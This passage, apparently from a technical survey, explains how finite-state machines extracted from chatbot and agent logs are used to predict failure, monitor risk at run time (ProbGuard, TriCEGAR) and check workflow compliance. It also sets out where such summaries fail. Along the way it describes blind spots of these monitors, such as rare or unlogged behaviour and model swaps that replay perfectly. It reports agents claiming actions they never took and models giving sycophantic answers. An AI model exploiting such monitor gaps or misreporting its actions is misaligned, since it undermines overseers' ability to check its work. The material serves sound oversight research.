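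TraceToChain could easily accept this chain. The longer-memory chain looks back only one state, and "check" follows "collect" on both attempts, so the extra memory makes no difference. The KS test could also miss the mismatch. In these conversations, 89% of successes come on the first attempt, compared with 82% in the chain, and with 200 successful runs the test rejects only when the gap reaches about ten percentage points.

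The shop could find the problem by giving the second attempt its own states or by comparing the chain's predictions for returning customers with what happened to them.

Predicting the effect of a change needs a further assumption. Suppose a better order form means nobody fails at "collect". Replacing 0.9 with 1 raises the predicted chance of success to 0.875. This assumes that the customers who used to fail there will do as well at "check" as everyone else, but they may have unusual orders and might do worse.

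#### Repeating the same task

Repeated runs can also reveal hidden conditions, such as the two secret versions of the shop's instructions. If five runs of the same case are independent, the chatbot should succeed in all five with probability $0.768^5$, or about 27%. Suppose instead that it succeeds 95% of the time under one version and 59% under the other, and that all five runs of a case use the same version. The average success rate is still about 77%, but the chatbot now succeeds in all five runs 42% of the time.

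*Measuring the Unmeasurable* proposes this gap as a quick warning sign. A large gap shows that the runs share some condition that the chain leaves out, though it doesn't identify the condition. It might be the prompt or the difficulty of the case.

### Comparing whole conversations

Another approach is to compare the chatbot's conversations with conversations that the machine generates. In *DIALFORK*, Burdisso and colleagues introduce FlowScore, a measure of how similarly two conversations unfold. It finds the closest match in one conversation for each turn in the other. With $e_i$ and $e'_j$ for the sentence embeddings of the turns, and $n$ and $m$ for their numbers,

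$$P=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\max_j e_i\cdot e'_j,\qquad R=\frac{1}{m}\sum_j\max_i e_i\cdot e'_j,\qquad \text{distance}=1-\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

FlowScore was the best of the methods tested at ranking simulated conversations by how early the chatbot left its procedure. Its average rank correlation was between 0.81 and 0.85, depending on the encoder, compared with 0.68 for counting how many opening turns two conversations shared word for word.

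Burdisso and colleagues point out that their version of this distance doesn't capture the order of the turns, because it embeds each turn separately. This is a serious flaw for testing a state machine, which could produce the right sentences in the wrong order and still score perfectly. For example, if you reversed a refund conversation so that it began with "goodbye" and ended with the order number, its distance from the original would be zero.

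Their other measure, FlowKL, is closer to a test of fidelity. It builds a graph of how often one kind of turn follows another in a set of reference conversations. It scores how well each conversation in the reference set and a new set follows the graph, then compares the two distributions of scores. Its rank correlation was 0.88, about the same as two existing measures that don't use a readable graph.

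FlowKL could show that a chatbot no longer behaves like the machine built from its old logs. But its formula skips any transition missing from the graph. If the refund chatbot started approving refunds straight after the greeting, which it had never done before, that step would not lower the score.

Burdisso and colleagues' method of building test data may be more useful to the shop than either measure. They reran a simulated conversation with the same random seed and changed the chatbot's instructions at a chosen turn. Thirty human annotators then rated how well conversations followed the workflow on a scale up to 100. The average rating was 14 for conversations that broke the workflow from the start, 58 for those with the latest change, and 94 for unaltered ones.

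The shop could plant a fault in a copy of its chatbot in the same way, for example by telling the copy to skip the date check, and then build a new machine from the copy's conversations. If the fault doesn't show up in the new machine, the shop shouldn't expect similar faults in the chatbot to show up in the original machine.

### Can people use the diagram?

A machine can predict a chatbot well and still be no help to a person. The claim that it is readable needs a separate test of whether people predict the chatbot better with the diagram than without it.

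Precise rules can still be hard to understand. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people to judge whether logical formulas would keep an agent in a capture-the-flag game safe and let it complete its task. On average they were right 45% of the time, close to the rate expected from guessing yes or no. They tended to approve the formulas, so they were less accurate on invalid formulas than on valid ones. A state diagram may be easier to read than a formula, but a manager with the same tendency could miss faults in the refund chatbot.

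Two studies of simulated robot teams tested summaries closer to a state diagram. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022), in *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the policy of a three-robot rescue team to 63 states and 577 transitions. They considered models with hundreds of states and transitions too complex for people, so they turned the most probable path into a small chart of which robot does what. With the chart, 116 participants answered 1.8 of 2 questions correctly on average, compared with 0.9 when they watched an animation of the path. The questions included which robots were needed to remove an obstacle, which a reader can find in the chart without predicting anything new.

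The later study, *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2025), is more relevant to transition diagrams, although it had only 20 participants. They got 3.1 out of 6 questions right with a graph of each robot's possible task sequences and their probabilities, and 4.25 right with a summary that listed which robots did which tasks and which tasks had to come first.

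Boggess and colleagues suggest that the graphs can mislead because each robot's most likely sequence may not be part of the team's most likely plan. A reader who follows the most likely arrows in the refund diagram can make a similar mistake. Refusal is the most likely step after a check, but two thirds of the conversations end in approval or escalation.

In both studies, participants' ratings differed much less between summaries than their answers did. Participants rated the better summaries significantly higher only for completeness, not for understanding or trust. Asking staff whether they like a diagram is therefore a poor way to find out whether they can use it. Neither study included a condition without a summary, so the results don't show how much the summaries helped.

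*Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) describes a better test. Participants studied a summary and then predicted the agent's actions in situations the summary left out. The tasks were a grid world and a medical simulator with disguised names, which limited how much people could rely on what they already knew. Limiting this would be harder with refunds, since most people can guess what a shop will do about a late return.

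A diagram that explains one chatbot may not distinguish it from another. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that separate summaries of two agents can look alike even when one agent is much more capable, if both act the same way in the situations chosen for the summaries. If the shop wants to use diagrams to compare an old chatbot with a new one, it should separately test whether the diagrams show how the two differ.

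Cho and colleagues compared predictions with and without a state machine, but they tested a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, rather than people. It correctly predicted a retail service agent's next step 28% of the time from the conversation alone, 52% with the full state machine, and 65% with only the probabilities and likely continuations from the current state. They chose this last format using the same data, so the 65% may be slightly too high. Still, the result suggests trying a display that shows one state at a time instead of the whole diagram, which may help people too.

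The shop could test this with its own staff. One group would get the diagram, and another would spend the same time reading sample conversations. Both would then predict the chatbot's next move in new cases. The cases would include plenty of late orders, because someone who always guesses "approve" would do well on a typical day's customers.

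## What extracted machines have been used for

Some uses of an extracted machine require high fidelity and others don't. If the refund shop wants to know how its chatbot decides on late returns, the machine's moves have to match the chatbot's. If it only wants to find the conversations most likely to have gone wrong, it needs a score that tends to be higher for those conversations, which even a machine that describes the policy badly can provide. Most of the evidence so far comes from tool-using agents, some of which serve simulated customers.

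### Predicting failure

Nine of the twelve collections that Cho and colleagues studied record whether each run succeeded, so they tested whether their machines could help predict the outcome. They replayed each run through the last-label machine and recorded features of each state, such as how often the agent visited it, how long the agent's messages were in that state, and how often errors occurred there. They added five measures of how improbable the run's transitions were, then trained a classifier to learn which combinations of these features go with failure.

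AUROC is the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On held-out runs, the AUROC was 0.941 for the telecom service agent, 0.864 for the airline agent, 0.799 for the coding agent SWE-agent, and 0.703 for SWE-smith, a synthetic coding collection.

Replay fitness alone scored about 0.50, no better than chance at predicting whether a run succeeded. The machines were built from both successful and failed runs, and they permit nearly every step of both. For the customer-service agents, a machine built only from successful runs even had the same structure as one built only from failures. Their successful and failed runs differed in how often the agents took each step.

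A state machine may not be necessary for these predictions. On SWE-agent, simple statistics such as the length of the run and the frequency of each label gave an AUROC of 0.720, well below the machine's 0.799. But when Cho and colleagues used the same type of classifier for both and added more statistics about the label sequence, the gap shrank to 0.793 against the machine's 0.813. Even that comparison gives the machine an advantage, because its features include message lengths and error rates, while the sequence statistics use only the labels. Each state is the latest label, so an analyst could calculate the average length of an "edit" message without building a machine.

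The transition probabilities contributed less. To classify a new run, one can build separate transition tables from successful and failed runs, then check which table makes the new run more probable. This gave an AUROC of only 0.626 on SWE-agent, though it did about as well as the full set of features on SWE-smith.

A more detailed machine can also be worse at predicting failure. With the same features and classifier, Alergia's machines had a lower AUROC than the last-label machines on eight of the nine collections in that test. In cross-validation on the telecom runs, Alergia's machines scored 0.748 and the last-label machines scored 0.923. Cho and colleagues attribute this to Alergia's extra states, which leave fewer observations per state. A refund machine that separates first refusals from second ones might describe the chatbot better but still be worse at identifying failed conversations.

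### Warning before the end

A prediction made after the conversation can help a supervisor choose which transcripts to read, but to rescue a conversation, the shop needs a warning while there is still time to act. Cho and colleagues replayed recorded runs step by step to simulate a monitor that gives such warnings. It raises an alarm when the agent loops too much, subject to a minimum number of different states, or when it stays in one state for at least five steps.

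On SWE-agent, the monitor raised its alarms 32% of the way through a run on average. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed failures and false alarms, was 0.904. But 84% of these runs fail, so flagging every run at the start would score 0.914. The table shows how little the alarms add. Its second column is the share of correct alarms divided by the reported improvement over chance.

| Runs | Runs that fail | Flagged runs that fail | Failures flagged |
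|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent (coding) | 84% | 86% | 96% |
| Airline service | 60% | 76% | 79% |
| Retail service | 33% | 31% | 60% |
| SWE-smith (coding) | 16% | 16% | 100% |

Only the airline alarms are much better than flagging runs at random. On SWE-agent, the percentages imply that the monitor flagged about 53 of the 63 successful runs in the test set. Stopping every flagged run would have saved a lot of computing but cut off most of the runs that went on to succeed.

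The AUROC doesn't depend on the failure rate in this way. A quarter of the way through a SWE-agent run, the machine's features gave an AUROC of 0.66, so they carry some early information. A stricter threshold makes better use of it. At the highest threshold Cho and colleagues tried, every alarm was correct, but the monitor caught only 11% of failures, on average 59% of the way through the run.

A rule that treats loops as a sign of failure can also be wrong. Failed SWE-agent runs contain about twice as many loops as successful ones, but on the WebArena website tasks the successful runs loop more. A customer who returns three pairs of shoes in one conversation would send the refund chatbot through the same states three times, even though nothing was wrong. The shop would have to set the threshold from its own logs and then test whether intervening helps, because a simulation on recorded runs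 can't show that.

### Comparing language models

The customer-service runs come from GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, four language models released in early 2025. The machine built from all four models' runs has perfect replay fitness, which Cho and colleagues attribute to the harness.

Part of this result comes from the labels for the agents' actions, which are mostly tool names, because the harness determines which tools exist. All four models also worked on the same tasks. A stronger test would run one model in several harnesses on the same task and compare the effect with that of changing the model.

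An inspector can't use the shared diagram to find out which model is running. If the refund shop's supplier replaced the model, the new conversations could replay perfectly on the old machine while the chatbot approved twice as many late returns. Replay fitness is much better at detecting a change of system than a change of model. When Cho and colleagues replayed runs from one collection on another collection's machine, fitness fell to between 0.00 and 0.51.

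Building a separate machine for each model gives a little more information about the model. A machine built from one model's airline runs replays another model's runs with a fitness of 0.962. The machines differ mostly in their transition probabilities, which can identify a model if it behaves distinctively enough. Suppose the shop knows that one model approves 55% of checked orders and another approves 80%. If the first is running, it takes about 19 independent decisions on average for the logs to be 20 times as probable under that model as under the other. If the rates are 55% and 60%, it takes about 580. Both figures assume the two models face the same mix of customers.

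The features for each state also differ between models. Cho and colleagues found this by training a failure predictor on each model's runs and testing it on the others'.

| Service agent | Same model | Different model | Range across different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 0.926 | 0.773 | 0.56–0.92 |
| Retail | 0.749 | 0.681 | 0.54–0.79 |
| Telecom | 0.956 | 0.905 | 0.82–0.99 |

The figures are AUROCs. Some predictors transfer well, but the worst perform close to chance, so a shop that changes its model should recheck its failure predictor even if the diagram looks the same.

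Comparing models is more demanding than predicting failure. To say a new model is more generous than the old one, the shop needs accurate probabilities for the same kinds of customers, so it has to split the table by input.

### Checking risk while the agent runs

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues propose their learned models for monitoring and auditing, among other uses. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, built and tested a monitor that uses a learned Markov chain to estimate the risk of a specific bad outcome. It works as follows:

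1. Experts define the unsafe outcome and a few yes-or-no facts that matter for it, such as whether the stove is on and whether the household robot is in the kitchen. Each possible combination of answers is a state.
2. The system counts transitions between these states in recorded runs and adds one to the count of every transition that the experts consider possible.
3. At each step of a new run, it calculates the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state.
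4. If this probability falls below a threshold, it intervenes. For language-model agents, it can add a warning to the prompt that names the safety rule, the present state and the risky transition. The agent still chooses its next action.

The calculation is the same as for any absorbing chain. Suppose the unsafe outcome for the refund chatbot is paying a refund without checking the order. With an angry customer and an unchecked order, the chatbot checks the order with probability 0.80, keeps talking with probability 0.15 and pays with probability 0.05. If the conversation is safe once the check is done, the risk $r$ satisfies

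$$r = 0.05 + 0.15r,$$

so $r = 0.05/0.85$, or about 6%. With a threshold of 0.95 on the probability of staying safe, the monitor would warn the chatbot.

Wang and colleagues tested household agents that run on GPT-4o-mini. Warnings in the prompt reduced unsafe behaviour by 65%, and the agents completed 80% as many tasks as they did without the monitor. Halting the agent under the strictest setting reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the agents completed fewer tasks than with warnings.

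They also tested the monitor on Apollo, a driving system that combines neural networks with handwritten rules and contains no language model. In seven simulated scenarios, the monitor always warned before the car broke a traffic law or collided. The earliest warning at a threshold with no false alarms came 15.84 seconds ahead, but lead times varied widely. At the most lenient threshold in the results, three of the seven warnings came less than a second ahead.

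The method guarantees that, given enough runs, the calculated probability is close to the true one. The guarantee doesn't cover the driving models, because Wang and colleagues deliberately used only 30 runs per scenario to see whether the monitor would help with realistic amounts of data. It also assumes that the system is a Markov chain over the chosen states. If the danger depends on how long the stove has been on, and no state records that time, more data won't correct the estimate.

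The probabilities of rare events are especially hard to estimate from small logs. Suppose the refund chatbot left a state 30 times and had four possible next states, one of which was an unsafe payment it never made. Adding one to every count gives the unsafe payment a probability of $1/34$, about 3%, while the plain frequency is zero. Neither number is very useful for estimating a risk that might be one in a thousand.

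The chain can mix the agent's behaviour with its surroundings, because the danger depends on both, so this use doesn't require a faithful picture of the policy. But the chain's states must include the right facts. Cho and colleagues ran their own version of ProbGuard on five collections, with labels in place of expert-chosen facts, and used it to predict task failure. Its average AUROC was 0.641, compared with 0.817 for their own features, even though they chose the best of 20 settings for ProbGuard on each collection. The test mainly shows how much worse ProbGuard performs without expert-chosen facts.

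*TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) is designed to remove the need for handmade states by constructing them from execution logs. It can build its model while the agent is running. The name refers to counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, an established software verification technique that starts with coarse states and splits them when the model predicts an error that the real system can't produce.

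TriCEGAR also uses a Markov decision process instead of a plain Markov chain. It has separate transition probabilities for each action, as NJFun's model did, so it can separate the risk of the agent's choice from the risk of the situation. For the refund shop, this could show whether unsafe payments rose because the chatbot made riskier choices or because more customers arrived angry.

### Steering a chatbot with a machine

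An extracted machine can also guide a chatbot. In *Chatbot Meets Pipeline*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2024) extract one from past service dialogues and use it to help a language model reply as the human agents did. They call the system DFA-LLM, where DFA stands for deterministic finite automaton.

A language model first gives each utterance a few short labels, such as "issues" and "battery". The algorithm arranges these into a tree, handling each round of the conversation separately and putting the most frequent labels first. It then merges states with similar continuations. If $p(t)$ and $p'(t)$ are the shares of dialogues that continue with label $t$ from two states, their similarity score is equivalent to

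$$\sum_t p(t)\,p'(t).$$

The score for two states is the chance that two dialogues, one drawn at random from each, continue with the same label. It is higher for predictable states. Two states that always lead to "refund" score 1, but two states with the same four equally common continuations score only 0.25, although they are just as alike. Merging can therefore leave duplicate states where conversations branch most.

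During a new conversation, the system labels the customer's message and moves to the matching state. It then picks five past dialogues that went through that state and puts them in the language model's prompt as examples.

Sun and colleagues compared DFA-LLM's replies with those of the same model without examples. With GPT-4, DFA-LLM's replies won 74.3% of the time on average across six service domains. Replies written with five randomly chosen examples won 66.9% of the time, and those written with five examples chosen by ordinary embedding search won 70.6%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from having examples at all, and using the machine to choose them adds a modest gain. The win rate measures the quality of replies, not whether the model followed the machine's path.

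#### When the machine describes the policy

The five examples influence GPT-4, but it can still reply in a way that no dialogue in that state contains. DFA-LLM's diagram therefore describes the human agents' conversations and what the designers would like the chatbot to do, which may differ from what the chatbot does.

This changes if the software enforces the machine. Suppose the refund shop's code blocks the payment tool until the chatbot has checked the order. Then no payment can come before a check, as the diagram shows, whichever language model is running. Approvals may still depend on the language model, so their probabilities have to come from the logs. The model can also write "I've refunded your order" without calling the payment tool, unless the code controls its messages too. If the machine makes every decision, as in the program that Vatsa and Eiers run without a language model,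 it describes the policy completely.

#### How closely language models follow a workflow

Many companies put the procedure in the prompt. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (Laskar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works. The team, at the telephone-software company Dialpad, extracted workflows from about 350,000 real support transcripts and turned them into written instructions. Automatic filtering and expert checks left 80 sets of instructions. Seventeen language models then handled 500 support cases with simulated customers and tools.

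A program checked that the model had called every required tool, recovered from any call to an unavailable tool, and ended the conversation. Five language models judged the conversations more strictly. One of them, GPT-5, was also among the seventeen models being tested. A conversation passed only if it met the program's checks, reached a suitable outcome, scored at least 4 out of 5 both for following the workflow and for respecting the company's limits, and contained no claim by the tested model to have done something it hadn't.

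| Model | Passed the program's checks | Passed the judges (average) | Following the workflow (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.6% | 45.0% | 3.51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.4% | 35.9% | 3.23 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 79.8% | 21.6% | 2.66 |
| Ministral-8B | 86.8% | 10.8% | 2.17 |

Even GPT-5.4, the best of the 17 models, passed fewer than half the cases. All the cases could be passed, because Laskar and colleagues kept only those in which a newer model, GPT-5.5, had produced a successful conversation. They didn't test GPT-5.5 itself, and newer models may comply more closely.

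The exact pass rates are uncertain because the five judges often disagreed. Their pass rates for GPT-5.4 ranged from 33.8% to 58.6%, and their average pairwise kappa was 0.524. But all five ranked it first and gave it a much lower pass rate than the program did.

The program's checks are too coarse to show whether a model follows the steps in order. A refund chatbot that issued the refund before checking the return window would still have called every required tool. A machine extracted from its logs would contain an arrow from "approve" to "check", and the shop could find the mistake by comparing that machine with the workflow in the prompt.

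## Where finite-state summaries of neural policies fail

Some neural policies have no exact finite-state equivalent, however many conversations the log contains. Others have one, but it is far too large to read, or the log lacks the evidence needed to build it. Even a finite-state machine that predicts every label correctly can miss a harmful reply, because the labels leave out most of what the chatbot wrote.

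### Histories that need different states

A finite-state machine treats all conversations in the same state alike from then on, so it can match a chatbot exactly only if the chatbot does the same. Two histories $h$ and $h'$ are equivalent if

$$\pi(a\mid hc)=\pi(a\mid h'c)\quad\text{for every continuation } c \text{ and move } a,$$

where $hc$ is the history $h$ followed by the turns in $c$. The continuation can be empty, so the condition covers the next move and all later ones. If the chatbot refuses two late customers now but would escalate only one of them after another complaint, their histories aren't equivalent.

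Each class of equivalent histories needs its own state, and one state per class is enough, so an exact finite machine exists only if there are finitely many classes. Marzouk gives the corresponding theorem for machines that only accept or reject sequences. Researchers who study random processes call such classes causal states, and *Pattern Discovery and Computational Mechanics* notes that their number can be finite, countably infinite or a continuum. *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (Barnett and Crutchfield, 2014) extends the idea to systems that respond to inputs, such as chatbots.

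A process with a long memory can have few states. One of Barnett and Crutchfield's examples is a random sequence of zeros and ones in which the ones always come in blocks of even length. A zero can come next only if the current block has an even number of ones so far. If you see only the most recent symbols and they are all ones, you can't work out whether that number is odd or even, however many symbols you see. No Markov chain with a fixed length of memory can therefore describe this process, but a machine with two states, "odd" and "even", describes it exactly.

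#### Counting complaints

Suppose the refund chatbot becomes more likely to give in with every complaint. After $n$ complaints, it concedes at its next move with probability $1-2^{-(n+1)}$. Every value of $n$ gives a different probability, so no two values can share a state, and an exact machine needs infinitely many. But a machine with four states, for 0, 1, 2, and 3 or more complaints, comes close:

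| Complaints | Chatbot concedes | Four-state machine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| 3 | 0.9375 | 0.9375 |
| 4 | 0.9688 | 0.9375 |
| 10 | 0.9995 | 0.9375 |

The machine's probabilities are off by at most 0.0625, and each extra state halves that limit. After ten complaints, the machine gives a 6.25% chance that the chatbot still won't concede, when the true chance is about 0.05%. This error is small as a difference in probability, but it matters for estimating how many persistent customers get nothing, which the machine overstates by a factor of 128.

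#### Repeating an order number

Suppose the customer gives a six-digit order number in the first turn, and the chatbot always ends the conversation by repeating it correctly, as in "I've refunded order 789012". There are a million possible numbers, and each leads to a different last message, so a machine that reproduces these messages needs a million states to carry the number from the first turn to the last. If the conversation passes through five stages in between, the machine needs a million states for each stage.

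A smaller machine is a poor approximation here. If all numbers are equally likely, a machine that can distinguish only 1,000 of them gets the last message right in one conversation out of a thousand.

Using a label such as CONFIRM-ORDER, which leaves out the order number, keeps the machine small, but the machine then can't show whether the chatbot refunded the right order. A chatbot that confused two customers' orders would produce the same labels.

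A better solution is to add a register, which is a named place for storing a value. One arrow in the diagram stores the order number in the register $r$, and a later arrow refunds order $r$. The slots in GUS, the 1977 travel-planning system, worked similarly. A register can also hold a count, so a single state with a register for $n$ describes the complaint-counting chatbot exactly.

Registers make the diagram harder to read, because the position in it alone no longer determines the reply. The reader also has to keep track of the stored values and, for the complaints, work out a formula. The usual state-merging algorithms don't add registers, so someone has to guess which values the chatbot uses.

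#### Finite, but not readable

A language model can't count complaints indefinitely, because it reads a limited amount of text at a time. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) describes how these models generate text using an equivalent finite-state Markov chain. A policy based on such a model therefore has finitely many states, but there can be far too many to draw. If each possible text is a state, a model that reads at most 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and has a vocabulary of 100,000 has about $10^{5000}$ states. A readable finite-state machine has to be an approximation, so its designer must decide which differences between conversation histories it can safely ignore.

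### Earlier turns that the state leaves out

Readable finite-state machines often keep only the latest label. *Old Habits Die Hard* provides some evidence of what this leaves out when a language model answers a series of questions. The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B on six datasets, with 100 conversations of 20 turns for each model-dataset pair. Neighbouring questions covered similar subjects, and the model's earlier answers stayed in the conversation.

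The transition table has two states, "present" and "absent", which record whether an answer contains a factual error, a refusal or sycophancy (following the user's expressed confidence or doubt instead of the facts), depending on the dataset. If the previous answer did not help predict the next, both rows would be the same, and the two probabilities of staying in the same state would add up to 1. On average they added up to 1.31. In one of the refusal datasets, the models refused 90% of the time after a refusal but only 33% of the time after an answer without one.

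The researchers then looked further back. They defined

$$\Delta_k = P(+\mid \underbrace{+,\dots,+}_{k}) - P(+\mid \underbrace{+,\dots,+}_{k-1},-),$$

where + means present, − means absent, and the last item in each list is the oldest. For refusals, $\Delta_2$ is the chance of refusing after two refusals minus the chance after one refusal that followed an ordinary answer. Under the first-order assumption, $\Delta_2$ and $\Delta_3$ would be zero. Both were much smaller than $\Delta_1$, but still positive. The latest answer therefore carries most of the information about the next one, and a two-state chain loses the rest.

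It is less clear how much of this is due to memory. A model with no memory might also refuse several similar questions in a row because they are all harmful. That would raise $\Delta_2$, since two refusals are stronger evidence of a harmful subject than one.

A test on Llama alone partly addressed this by holding the question fixed and comparing what happened after different earlier answers. The two probabilities of staying added up to 1.17 and 1.05 on the refusal datasets, compared with 1.57 and 1.59 in the main test, which averaged over all three models. This comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the persistence came from the questions.

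Whether Llama showed the behaviour depended partly on the conversation. For 9% to 33% of the questions that occurred more than once in the conversations on similar subjects, depending on the dataset, Llama showed the behaviour in one answer but not in another. It always chose the most probable next token, so the difference should come from the earlier turns.

#### Adding memory where the errors are

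Each state could record more labels, but 20 labels already give 8,000 possible triples. More detailed states can also make a machine worse on new conversations. When Cho and colleagues raised $k$ from 1 to 2 in k-tails, their airline machine became 19 times as large, and its replay fitness on new runs fell from 0.973 to 0.773.

Splitting only the states where errors cluster is usually better. The shop can calculate each state's prediction error on conversations it didn't use to build the machine, then read some of the conversations that pass through the states with the highest error. Splitting "ask-id" and "check" according to whether the chatbot had already refused would be enough to remove the false escalation path from the three refund logs. That would add two states to the original seven.

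The diagram then has two boxes called "check", and a reader needs to know how they differ. The shop should also test each split on fresh conversations, because if it tries enough splits, some will seem to help by chance.

### Beliefs that change by degrees

Earlier turns can also be evidence about something hidden. The shop in the earlier example secretly splits its conversations equally between lenient instructions, which lead to approval of 90% of late returns, and strict ones, which lead to approval of 10%. A hidden Markov model needs only two states for this, but someone reading the log can't see which state a conversation is in. At best, they can calculate the probability of each set of instructions, known as a belief, and update it after every decision.

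The probability of the lenient version starts at 0.5 and rises to 0.9 after one approval and 81/82, or 0.988, after two. The predicted chance of approval for the next late item therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.82, then to 0.890 and 0.899, approaching 0.9 without reaching it. Each further approval changes the prediction slightly, so a machine whose state depends only on the visible history needs infinitely many states to predict a process with two hidden states.

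If the version can change during a conversation, the order of the decisions matters too. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a switch between consecutive decisions. The chance that the next decision is an approval is then about 0.40 after an approval followed by a refusal, but about 0.60 after a refusal followed by an approval. A longer conversation can produce very many different beliefs.

*Identifiability of finite-state ε-machines from finite summaries* (2026) covers the easier case, where finitely many predictive states are enough even though the visible process isn't a Markov chain. But most random processes need infinitely many predictive states, according to Marzen and Crutchfield (2017) in *Nearly Maximally Predictive Features and Their Dimensions*. Jurgens and Crutchfield (2021), in *Divergent Predictive States*, call this the generic situation for processes generated by hidden Markov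 chains.

#### Dividing beliefs into bands

The obvious approximation is to divide the beliefs into bands, such as "probably strict", "unclear" and "probably lenient", and make each band a state. Marzen and Crutchfield calculate how many bands this takes. If $d$ is the amount of information about the future that the bands lose, the number of states grows no faster than about

$$\left(\frac{1}{d}\right)^{D}$$

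as $d$ gets small. Here $D$ is the box-counting dimension, which measures how thoroughly the beliefs fill the space available to them. In three examples with three hidden states each, it was about 0.3, 1.8 and 1.9. Cutting the loss to a tenth would therefore take up to about twice as many states in the easiest example and up to 80 times as many in the hardest. Remembering a fixed number of recent labels can be far less efficient, because the corresponding exponent has no upper limit.

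A finite log can support only a finite number of states, and that number tends to rise with the amount of data. In their test on one simple process, the average number of inferred states grew in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data. So the chatbot hasn't necessarily changed if the refund machine gains a few states every month.

States defined by probability bands, such as "60–80% likely to be lenient", are harder to interpret than ordinary states. Anyone can check in a transcript whether the chatbot has looked up an order, but no single turn puts a conversation in the 60–80% band.

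#### Evidence from activations

The beliefs discussed so far belong to a person reading the log, who has to guess the instructions that the chatbot already has. The chatbot's network might also compute a probability about the customer, such as the chance that a parcel really never arrived, and the chatbot's generosity might vary smoothly with that probability. The chatbot's policy would then have infinitely many classes of history.

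In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for such beliefs in a much simpler setting. They used 40 hidden Markov models, each with three or four hidden states, to generate strings of 20,000 letters (F, Q and sometimes V). They gave these strings to six open language models of modest size, including Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Because they knew the process behind each string, they could calculate the correct belief at every letter.

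They then fitted a linear regression to predict that belief from the language model's activations. At the best layer, the regression explained 83% to 99% of the variation on positions not used for fitting. When they shuffled the beliefs, it explained almost none.

To test whether the language models use this information, the researchers altered the activations at the last ten letters to match a different belief. The predictions for the next letter shifted towards what the new belief implied. Inserting a random belief didn't shift them in that direction.

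This is good evidence that a language model can carry a continuous summary of what it has read, but weaker evidence about chatbots, since random letters are very different from conversation and the predictions took 5,000 to 10,000 letters to settle. Balcells and colleagues also leave open whether the belief influences anything beyond the next letter. In one of the four families of processes, the belief and the next-letter probabilities contain the same information, so the regression can't show which one the activations represent.

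The results also give some reason to think that finite-state machines could summarize the model's predictions. In the four main examples, Qwen3.5-9B predicted about as accurately as a calculation that uses only the last 4 to 11 letters. With a two-letter alphabet, a finite-state machine needs 16 states to remember the last four letters and 2,048 to remember the last eleven. Similar accuracy doesn't mean that the calculation and the model make the same predictions, but it suggests that the model's output may be simpler than its activations.

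### Behaviour missing from the log

Even when a small exact machine exists, the log may lack some of its transitions. If a behaviour occurs in 1 of 10,000 conversations, the chance that it is absent from 10,000 independent logs is

$$(1-0.0001)^{10{,}000}\approx 0.37.$$

Even if 10,000 logs contain no examples, the true rate could be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. For a shop with a million conversations a year, that could mean about 300 cases annually.

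Cho and colleagues' bound gives the number of independent logs needed to see every transition at least once. For the refund machine, whose rarest transition occurred in 1 of 1,000 conversations, the bound was about 5,200 logs for a 5% risk of missing a transition. If the rarest transition occurred in 1 of 10,000 conversations, the bound would be about 52,000 logs.

The shop has to assume a rate for the rarest behaviour to use the bound, so the bound can't show that nothing rarer exists. The bound also doesn't account for the step that deletes transitions seen only once. A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 conversations has only a 26% chance of appearing in two or more of 10,000 logs, so the machine would probably lack it 74% of the time, rather than the 37% expected without deletion.

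Cho and colleagues found that dependence between runs also raised the number of runs they needed, by about 11% on average. For a refund shop, the increase could be much larger. If a fault occurs only during the Christmas sale, the shop won't find it in 52,000 conversations from the summer.

Test conversations can fill some of the gaps, for example by mentioning a lawyer, but they don't help with triggers that nobody has thought of.

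#### An "unknown" state

A finite-state machine should also mark where the logs contain too little evidence to estimate a move's probability. Adding one to every count hides these gaps, because it gives a definite probability even to moves that never occurred.

When a conversation takes a step that is missing from the log, or reaches a state with too few visits to support a prediction, sending it to an explicit "unknown" state is more honest. The shop can track how many conversations reach this state. A sudden rise would be a reason to read transcripts and rebuild the finite-state machine.

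An "unknown" state leaves gaps in the diagram, and readers may assume the state is unimportant because few arrows lead to it. Leaving that state can also be hard. A machine that tracks only the last label can resume at the next familiar label, but one that distinguishes first checks from second ones may be unable to determine which "check" state to return to.

### Changed customers, prompts and models

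The coverage bound assumes that future conversations come from the same source as the logged ones. *Old Habits Die Hard* shows that a table can change when only the order of the questions changes. When the same language models received the questions in random order, so that the subject kept changing, the sum of the two staying probabilities fell from 1.31 to 1.06 on average. In one refusal dataset, the probability of another refusal after a refusal fell from 0.89 to 0.68.

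A shop that used the first table would be wrong about customers who jump from subject to subject. As in the return-window example, the table changes with the customers, and the remedy is again to condition the transitions on the input. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) describes a suitable kind of diagram, in which the probability of each transition depends on both the action and the observation. If the shop logs the prompt version, that can be one of the inputs.

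With seven states and ten kinds of customer message, conditioning on inputs can lengthen the table from seven rows to 70, and a diagram with that many labelled arrows is hard to follow. The shop may do better to print the rows for one kind of message at a time, such as complaints about late parcels.

Replacing the language model may require a new finite-state machine, because none of the old counts describe the new model. The "unknown" state won't necessarily reveal the change, since the new model can take the same steps with different frequencies.

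### Differences within a label

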